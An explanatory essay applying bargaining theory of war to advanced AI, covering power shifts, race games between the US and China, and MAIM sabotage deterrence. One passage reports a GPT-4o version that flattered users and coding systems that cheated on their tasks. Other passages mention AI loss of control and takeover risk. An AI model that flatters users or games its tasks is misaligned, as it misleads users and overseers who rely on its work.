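# How Advanced AI Could Lead to Costly Conflict, and How It Might Be Prevented

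## Why rivals fight costly wars, and what AI could change

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause wars that leave every side worse off. It could give one state a sudden military advantage, make it harder to tell which of two rivals is stronger, shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and give small groups the means to kill large numbers of people. Scholars of international relations and analysts of AI policy study these risks mostly as they apply to the United States and China, but they also consider smaller wars and armed groups. Much of their work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most of them, though authors set different thresholds for both.

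To explain how AI could cause a war, we first need to explain why wars happen at all, and the standard explanation starts from a puzzle. War kills people, wrecks property and uses up money, so whatever terms two states reach after fighting, both would have done better to agree on them beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) turned this observation into a test for theories of war. A theory has to explain why two leaders who both knew that war would be costly
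 failed to find a deal, not just why an attack might look attractive to somebody.

Several familiar explanations for war don't show why states fight instead of settling. The lack of a world government means nothing stops states from fighting, but it doesn't stop them from striking a bargain either. Two states may also each expect to gain more than they lose from a war, but Fearon pointed out that both may still expect to gain more from a settlement. He left aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms, though he thought both important in practice. He argued that nobody can judge how much irrationality contributes to war without first working out why rational governments would fight.

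### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 to whoever holds all of it, such as a stretch of territory. Let x be the share that goes to A, which leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything, and otherwise B does. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. A can then expect p − cA from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting. B prefers any split that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which is to say any x below p + cB. Both prefer peace whenever

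p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, unless the ends of the scale cut it short. Some settlement therefore exists as long as war costs anything, and the range is wider when war is costlier.

In Fearon's example, two players can split 100 dollars however they agree, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30 dollars, from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31.

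The costs of war here are measured relative to the stakes. A war over worthless desert is costly in this sense even if few people die, because neither side has much to win. A government that believes its survival is at stake will give the same number of deaths less weight, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. This matters for AI because many of the fears about it are fears for survival.

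### Three ways for bargaining to fail

Leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that their rivals do not. If both players in the money example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars can satisfy them both. Two sides that want to avoid a war could share what they know, but each also wants a good deal, and so has reason to exaggerate its strength or, sometimes, to hide it. Fearon called this combination private information with incentives to misrepresent it. He showed that if B can announce how hard it would resist without giving anything up or taking a risk, A's demand will typically be the same whatever B announces, since a weak B would say the same thing as a strong one.

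A costly signal can be more convincing. It is an act that rivals believe because an actor with other intentions would not think it worth taking. Examples include building weapons, signing alliances and mobilising troops. But a signal of resolve often works because it creates a real risk of war that an irresolute state would not accept. A rational government may therefore accept some risk of a war it does not want in order to show that it would fight one.

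Fearon illustrates hidden strength with Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances therefore added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge in negotiations. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

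It is uncertain how often hidden strength matters this much. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders saw a rival stand firm in a crisis and concluded that their own chances of winning were lower than they had thought, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve.

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon listed such indivisible stakes as another possible cause of war but found the explanation unconvincing, because governments can usually find something else to trade and can in principle take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a war over an indivisible prize is itself a kind of lottery, and a destructive one, so both sides would prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds. But they have no assurance that the loser would accept the result, which makes the indivisible prize a case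 of Fearon's remaining category, commitment problems.

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would accept fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Fearon compared one form of it to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Among states, this danger arises when striking first greatly improves a side's chance of winning. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.3 if it struck second. If their combined costs of war are less than the difference, 0.4, every division of the prize leaves at least one side with a reason to launch a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that this problem alone had caused many wars. The European powers of 1914, for example, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely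 that the advantage of striking first makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals that will hold. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike.

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Russia's growing army alarmed German leaders before 1914. Russia could in principle have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans once it was strong, but no one would have believed the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms, even if it does not fear invasion. The two sides can end up fighting even when they agree on who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly.

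### Shifting power

Powell argued that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. That explanation accounts poorly for long wars, in which the two sides have had years to learn each other's strength. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, he noted, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The explanation also gives an odd reading of 1939, when Britain went to war because, as it became less uncertain about what would satisfy Hitler, its government concluded that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted.

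He traced several commitment problems to a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. To prevent an attack today, a weak state that expects to become strong must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting. Some of these concessions usually have to come later, but the rival can foresee that the state, once strong, will concede no more than it has to. The rival attacks if today's concessions and the later ones it believes it will get add up to less than it could gain by war.

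The condition takes a simple form if fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Let Δ be the rise in one side's chance of winning. The declining side then prefers war when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

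The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. States sometimes bargain over sources of strength, such as a mountain pass, so that each concession invites another demand. In an earlier model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, the weaker side keeps conceding to small demands without a war, as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War requires a jump in the odds of winning, and Powell calculated that the jump must be fairly large if fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize.

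Two of Powell's other cases do not require a shift in power between the states themselves. A ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power at home. A state may also choose war because it is tired of paying for deterrence. If both sides expect an arms race to last forever, gambling on a single war can seem less expensive than continuing to arm. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union could "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

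### A worked example

Whether a shift in power leads to war can depend heavily on the numbers, as a small example shows. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 now and 4 later, for a total of 5. A is the rising power. If B attacks today, it has a 0.5 probability of winning everything, and it loses 0.5 from the war whether or not it wins. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2 to B. To keep the peace today, A can give B at most all of today's prize, worth 1. Later, A will give B only as much as B could then gain by fighting.

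If B's chance of winning falls to 0.4, fighting later would be worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.1 to B, so A has to leave B that much. Peace is then worth up to 2.1 to B, and it holds. If B's chance falls to 0.1, fighting later would be worth −0.1, so A doesn't have to offer B anything. Peace is then worth 1 to B at best, and B attacks.

| B's later chance of winning | War's cost to B | Value to B of attacking now | Most that peace can give B | Result |
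|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | B attacks |
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | Peace |

In the last row, B faces the same collapse in its power but does not attack, because a war that costs 3 would leave it worse off than having nothing. If B's power will fall to 0.1, any cost above 1.5 deters it from attacking.

B may attack even if it isn't sure that the collapse is coming. Suppose that its later chance of winning will either stay at 0.5 or fall to 0.1, and that both sides will know which before they bargain again. B can count on 1.5 later if its chance stays at 0.5, and on nothing if it falls. Peace is then at least as good for B as attacking only if 1.5 times the chance of no collapse is at least 1, so B attacks if it thinks the chance of collapse is more than one in three.

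The example makes three strong assumptions. War settles the dispute permanently, so A cannot recover from defeat and try again. A cannot commit to being generous later. A also takes everything the two sides save by not fighting, and the one-in-three threshold is very sensitive to this last assumption. If war would also cost A 0.5, and A could be relied on to keep only what it could have won by force, the threshold would rise to about 94 percent. B's expectations about how a stronger A would behave can therefore matter as much as its estimate of A's future strength.

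Critics have questioned how well models of this sort explain particular wars. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient. On this view, explaining why one crisis ended in war and another did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had partly anticipated this criticism. States always have secrets and always lack a world court that can enforce their promises, so neither fact alone can explain why only some disputes turn violent. But disputes differ in how fast power is shifting, how much war would cost, and how much an attacker gains by going first. AI could change all three, and the models are better suited to showing which changes raise the risk of war than to forecasting a particular war.

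### What AI could change

*Larger and faster shifts in power.* *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Powell's mechanism to the United States. Patell and Guest think the country has some chance of acquiring AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. A small lead could compound into a large one. At the extreme, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to secure the outcomes it wants against all others and to keep that position. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI can provide such an advantage, but a rival could attack on suspicion alone, as B does in the example. They note that authors disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is.

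AI capabilities are hard to observe. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres, but they cannot show what the software inside a data centre can do. Like Japan in 1904, a government that proves its strength may lose its advantage, because a rival that learns of a flaw in its own networks will repair it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how serious this problem is. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal would also require states to race openly, which a state with a secret advantage has the least reason to do.

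If AI systems let a state find and strike targets within minutes, going first could become more valuable, and leaders would have less time to send or read signals. Fearon thought that belief in the value of striking first was harmful in July 1914 because it left room for only a few costly signals before both sides were committed to war. Speed could also help prevent war if it gave leaders an accurate picture sooner or made it safe to respond only after an enemy's first strike.

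*Easier ways to do harm.* AI that guides an amateur through making a biological weapon, or that carries out cyberattacks on its own, would make great damage easier to do and increase the number of actors who could do it. Doubling the number of such actors from ten to twenty would raise the number of pairs that might come into conflict from 45 to 190. Some of these actors would be hard to bargain with, because a victim cannot negotiate with or threaten an attacker it cannot identify. In the same 2025 collection, James Fearon ranked the spread of these capabilities above war between great powers as a threat to national security.

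*Better tools for monitoring and negotiation.* AI could search satellite images for signs of a broken agreement, and complicated disputes for trades that human negotiators had missed. Kreps suggests that AGI might improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding between states. These tools address the problem of private information, but they help with commitment only where they make broken promises easier to detect and punish. Better information could also lead a declining state to attack sooner if it showed how much power that state was about to lose.

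### Five hard problems

RAND, an American research organisation, has drawn up a widely cited list of ways advanced AI could threaten national security. Mitre (2025) presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd a month earlier. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent in the field.

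The first item on the list is the sudden appearance of "a decisive wonder weapon", as Mitre put it in testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025). In the bargaining model, this is a jump in the odds of winning, the case in which Powell expects trouble. The second is a systemic shift in national power, which could happen more slowly, through economic growth or scientific progress. States would have more time to adjust, and Fearon's model of gradual concessions gives some reason to think they could do so without a war, though on terms that one of them would dislike.

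The other three problems fit the model less neatly. The first is that non-experts might gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction. The second is that AI systems might act as independent entities with aims no government chose, so the two unified states in Fearon's model would no longer be the only decision-makers. The third is instability, by which Mitre and Predd mean the dangers of the race itself. States hurrying to be first may miscalculate and fight, even if nobody ever builds the weapon they all fear.

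The five problems are a useful checklist of dangers but a one-sided guide to overall risk, because they leave out ways AI could make peace easier. They also interact. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, records his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. This could happen if a government brought all advanced AI under one secret, heavily guarded programme to keep it from terrorists, and so convinced a rival state that a wonder weapon was on the way.

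### Expected damage, and six ways to reduce it

Trade-offs of this kind call for a common measure. Expected damage is the probability of each kind of conflict multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all kinds:

expected damage = P1 × H1 + P2 × H2 + … + Pn × Hn

Here P1 is the probability of the first kind of conflict over some period, H1 is the harm it would cause, and so on for each kind. The kinds are defined so that no conflict is counted twice. In a hypothetical example, a 10 percent chance of a border clash that kills 1,000 people adds 100 expected deaths to the sum, while a 0.1 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million adds 100,000. A policy that halved the chance of the clash but doubled the chance of the nuclear war would nearly double the total expected deaths.

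In the bargaining model, making wars more destructive widens the bargaining range, which makes them rarer, but each one that happens does more harm. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how strongly governments respond to the greater destruction, and neither Fearon's algebra nor Powell's determines which.

There are six broad views on how to prevent a costly conflict over AI. The first is that the United States and its allies should stay so far ahead that no rival could expect to gain by challenging them. The second, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. The third is that governments should negotiate limits on developing the most dangerous systems and verify that others comply. The fourth, which includes Patell and Guest's strategy of restraint, is that a leading state should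 reassure rivals that it will not threaten their survival. Governments could combine this reassurance with defences that make an attack on them less likely to succeed. The fifth, which Fearon held in 2025, is that nuclear weapons will keep the great powers from invading one another however capable AI becomes. The sixth is that developers should build AI systems that can reach agreements without fighting, since these systems may one day negotiate and make threats on behalf of people.

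## Staying ahead of rivals

Those who want the United States to stay ahead reason that a state with no chance of winning a war gains nothing by starting one. In the bargaining model, if a rival has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1 and war would cost it 0.2, it values war at 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it would rather get nothing than fight. Peace then doesn't depend on whether the rival trusts the leader to be generous later.

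A lead is best at preventing war when everyone can see it and nobody expects it to change. Both sides then find it harder to overrate their chances, and neither has a reason to fight now rather than later. A preventive attack is more likely while the lead is still growing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), he argues that any government that takes AGI's power seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. He warns that a country only months behind might never catch up. He expects any arms control deal to be unstable if the race is close, because either side could too easily break out of it by resuming work and reaching superintelligence first, and each would fear that the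 other was about to. He thought the odds of a good enough treaty were slim.

The US government also talks of a race. The White House called its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, and it has since pursued diplomacy alongside competition. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

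Safety is another argument for a large lead. A country that is two years ahead can spend a year testing its systems and still be ahead, which a country with a two-month lead can't do. In the draft thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model. If the leading team's advantage is large enough, it may be able to take as much care as society as a whole would want and still win. This benefit depends on the leader using some of its lead for safety.

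Supporters of a lead also argue that an authoritarian victory would be worse than the race. A government whose police and soldiers are machines has less to fear from mutiny or revolt, so a dictatorship armed with superintelligence might last indefinitely and impose its terms on other countries. Supporters say that avoiding this could justify a higher risk of accidents. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) objects to weighing these dangers against each other. On this view, catastrophic and irreversible risks limit which strategies are permissible, and a government may favour its own country's interests only within that limit. But a permanent dictatorship would also be irreversible, so the same principle might count against losing the race as well as running it recklessly.

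### A faster race in the open

Kreps argues for speed because it would shorten the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, whoever wins. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In the open race that Kreps proposes, companies could keep their designs and training data secret, but governments and competitors could see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress.

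Governments and companies could get the better prediction that she expects from AGI without sharing a single system. Each could run its own forecasting system while agreeing with the others on common formats and testing methods. Two rivals could then compare forecasts of what a blockade might lead to, and might agree on the likely consequences even if they distrusted each other's intentions.

Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage worth keeping. She proposes small steps, using signs that don't require intrusive inspections, such as data centres' energy use. She also recognises that governments could come to rely on the same mistaken forecasts.

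Another difficulty with Kreps's argument is that a shorter period of uncertainty squeezes the same change in power into fewer years, and Powell's work suggests that large, rapid shifts are the hardest to bargain over. Brundage, writing in the same collection, also draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In his account, the superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after spending a long time developing ideas about deterrence and investing in talks between their diplomats and armed forces. AI might change the balance within weeks or months. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Her proposal to shorten the wait is more attractive if the wait would otherwise last decades than if the change is already under way.

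Openness also sits awkwardly with staying ahead, because a leader that publishes enough to reassure its rivals may help them catch up.

### Why both sides may race

Two countries may race even though both would prefer not to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents a simple model of how this can happen. Each country chooses between careful development and racing, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets B, the gain from adopting AGI built by another country. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a loss c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

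Racing against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the increase is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the outcome depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 2.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| The first is careful, the second races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
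| The first races, the second is careful | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When c is 1, a country gets 7 rather than 6 by racing against a careful rival, and 5 rather than 3 by racing against a rival that races. Racing is better whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country gets 5 rather than 6 by racing against a careful rival, so neither has a reason to abandon joint caution. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, getting 3 rather than 1. This is a coordination game, and joint caution requires both countries to believe that the risks are high and each to be confident that the other is being careful.

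In the model, a second racer adds no danger. Once one country races, both suffer the full harm, so the other protects nobody by being careful. Abraham and colleagues point out that the results could change without this assumption. In the example, if a second racer added more than 2 to the harm, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime, and if one cheats, the other races from then on. Suppose c is 1 and each round without AGI brings a country 1 if both are careful and 0.8 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0.5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, staying careful is worth 15 to each country and cheating is worth about 13.5, so an agreement can hold. If the chance is 50 percent, the figures are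 7 and 7.4, so both countries have a reason to cheat. Cooperation is therefore harder when governments think AGI is close, because there is less time left to punish cheating.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), builds a less hopeful sequence of models of the United States and China. It starts with a single prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. (Advocates of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage can be stabilising.) Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow suddenly from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten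 both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Both governments might then gain by preventing the technology from spreading.

Repetition makes matters worse in Root's models but can help in the other study. The results need not conflict, because a threat to punish cheating works only if the victim will still be strong enough to carry it out, and a sudden weapon could leave it too weak. In both studies, countries have more reason to cooperate when the risks they share are large compared with what they could gain by winning.

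### How much risk would make stopping worthwhile?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers. They also expect a race to undermine liberal democracy, which is one of the things it is supposed to protect, and to raise the risk that people lose control of the technology.

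*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how likely disaster must be before it makes sense for rivals to hold back from building superintelligence. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. In his view, a country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, but one that holds back from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats. Ash concluded that mutual restraint would make sense only if the probability of disaster were well above 50 percent.

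The essay compares two countries that can each build superintelligence or stop. Let W be the value of winning with the AI under control, D the harm of losing control of it, and q the probability that the winner loses control. Building while the other country has stopped is then worth (1 − q) × W − q × D. Stopping is better if the other side stops too and

q > W / (W + D).

If disaster would be nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if the two are equal. Above the threshold, the countries are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But the threshold rises the more a leader values winning. One reader replied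 that a leader who expected superintelligence to prevent death from old age might value winning very highly.

The harm of losing the race does not appear in this formula, although in the RAND model a worse second place makes racing more tempting. They differ because the countries in the RAND model keep developing AGI even when both are careful, so one of them still comes second, whereas nobody loses if both stop completely. Fear of an authoritarian victory is thus a stronger objection to an agreement to slow down than to a full stop, provided that each side can be sure the other has stopped. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely because certain defeat looks worse. That follows if they expect their rivals to keep going, so it is very important that states can check whether their rivals have stopped.

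A large lead can also reduce the leader's interest in stopping. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both countries race, losing would be as bad for it as winning would be good, and disaster would again be nine times as bad as losing. The leader would then prefer a race to a joint stop whenever the risk of disaster is below about 8 percent. Two evenly matched countries would both prefer a joint stop at any level of risk, though each would be tempted to cheat if the risk were below 10 percent.

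An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a close race makes a truce more sensible because cooperation could help both superpowers get transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance between them. Aschenbrenner saw the same closeness as a reason to expect cheating. Both have a point, since neither side in a close race gives up much by agreeing to stop, but a small amount of cheating may be enough to win. A truce would need ways to detect cheating before the cheater won.

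### How far ahead is the United States?

If a few months could decide the race, as Aschenbrenner thought, the size of the American lead matters a great deal. Analysts often measure it by how long Chinese models, or models anyone can download, take to match the test scores of the best American ones. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, the Lawfare article said it was still unclear whether China had caught up. Brundage expected other countries to stay close behind by default, because American companies were far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models. These countries would still need computing power to adapt and run stolen models, so he expected chips to be their main constraint.

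Estimates of how many months one country's AI models are ahead of another's leave out much that matters in a conflict. Test scores for released models don't show what companies or armed forces are using in secret. Brundage argues that even an exact count of each country's chips would not show which is ahead, because one country may control a data centre in another, the same chips can serve very different purposes, and a better training method gets more out of each chip. A gap in model quality also doesn't measure how widely a country's businesses and armed forces use AI. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on putting them to use.

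CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. If China places less value on reaching AGI first, payoff tables that treat China and the United States as identical may overstate how much China wants to race. An American sprint toward AGI could increase that desire by convincing Chinese leaders that AGI is worth more than they had thought.

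### Turning capability into power

CNAS argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance. The AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases turning it into power might prove unworkable.

The report names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, strengthen a state's influence over the information people around the world receive, and provide new military capabilities. It could also get out of control on a large scale, or have later political effects. These last two can weaken a country, and the report recommends cushioning society against AGI so that it does not damage social cohesion.

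*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, separates the sprint to advanced AI from the longer competition to benefit from it. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, as they are in other complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Success in the longer competition depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the losses from these accidents. If one country gains 100 from AI but loses 40 to accidents and disruption, while a slower one gains 80 and loses 10, the slower country has the larger net benefit, 70 to 60. Resilience could therefore make a country stronger as well as safer.

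Slow conversion would give a rival time to adapt and bargain, so the leader would be less able to dictate terms and the rival would have less reason to attack in a panic. But the five mechanisms may work at different speeds. New factories take years to build, while a cyberweapon can be used as soon as it is written, and a leader might need only one decisive application. CNAS also sees some value in being ahead. It recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI development, and that it prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets there first. The second recommendation makes sense only if a lead in AGI can be undone, and China could likewise try to copy or steal American AGI.

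### Cutting corners to win

Brundage bases his claim that racing leads to corner-cutting mainly on the behaviour of AI companies. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas in 2023 companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

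Brundage accepts that testing became faster partly because companies got better at it, but if that were the whole explanation, he would expect them to fix more known or easily discoverable problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and users reported that several coding systems cheated on the problems they were given. These failures show that companies under competitive pressure released flawed products, but not how much the pressure was to blame. They did limited harm, and Brundage worries more about the same habits once armed forces depend on AI.

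Most of Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting concerns American companies competing with one another. A company that is a month ahead of its nearest American competitor feels the same pressure whether China is six months or three years behind. This weakens a possible reply from supporters of a national lead, that corner-cutting is a feature of close races and a country far enough ahead can slow down. The US government could relieve some of the pressure between companies by imposing common safety standards on them without waiting for an agreement with China, although any delay this caused would use up part of the national lead.

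## Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that is losing the race to superintelligence can try to stop the leader instead of speeding up or accepting defeat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state will hesitate to make a bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage it.

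The argument begins with the state that is behind, which has reason to fear for its survival whether or not the leader can control the superintelligence it builds. If the leader keeps control, the gap in power could be like that between the conquistadors and the Aztecs, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The leader could promise to behave well, but it would face an extreme form of Powell's commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia, for example, would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

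They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then turn into an enormous gap in capability. Humans would also supervise very little of the work, which would make them more likely to lose control.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could act on these fears because advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects to lose its project just before completion has less reason to start it.

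In the bargaining model, sabotage is a preventive attack that costs less than a war. A state might therefore use it against a shift in power too small to be worth a war. MAIM keeps the peace only if the leading state foresees the sabotage and holds back.

### From spying to open attack

Strategists call the range of possible responses an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on its rival's projects. It can move on to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that starting low gives the rival a chance to back down, and that a mild measure may be enough.

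Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rivals would sabotage one another's AI projects by default, but they don't expect the result to be stable without further measures. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. They also recommend building data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and finding ways for rivals to check how those data centres are being used. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as preparation to seek dominance.

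Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. It does little to stop terrorists, who have no data centres to lose. The second part is therefore nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from them. The third is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces so that it does not fall behind.

Strong security keeps terrorists from stealing a model, but it also keeps rival governments from seeing what the model can do. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. A middle level might keep out criminals while letting in the most capable spies, though companies would then be deliberately leaving their secrets exposed.

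Competitiveness can make sabotage less likely if it keeps the gap between rivals small. But a leader that becomes more competitive widens the gap and gives its rivals more reason to interfere. One defender of the paper, replying to critics online, suggested that stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

### Preventing a project instead of punishing an attack

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two kinds of deterrence differ at almost every step.

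| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to stop | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| What triggers a response | An attack that has begun | A judgement that a project is becoming dangerous |
| What the response does | Destroys what the attacker values | Disables the project |
| What the responding side must preserve | Weapons that survive the first strike | The ability to see and reach the project |
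| What a mistaken alarm leads to | Retaliation for an attack that never happened | Sabotage of a harmless project |

A government that sabotages a rival's project has to predict what the unfinished project will become, while one that retaliates needs to know what has already happened. If the government considering sabotage waits for proof, it may be too late. Mazarr argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that MAIM therefore inverts the logic of the Cold War. In his account, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with striking first, whereas peace under MAIM depends on governments being constantly ready to strike first.

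In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger, an attacker the victim can identify, and retaliatory forces that are very likely to survive and reach their targets. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these features and might lack the other three.

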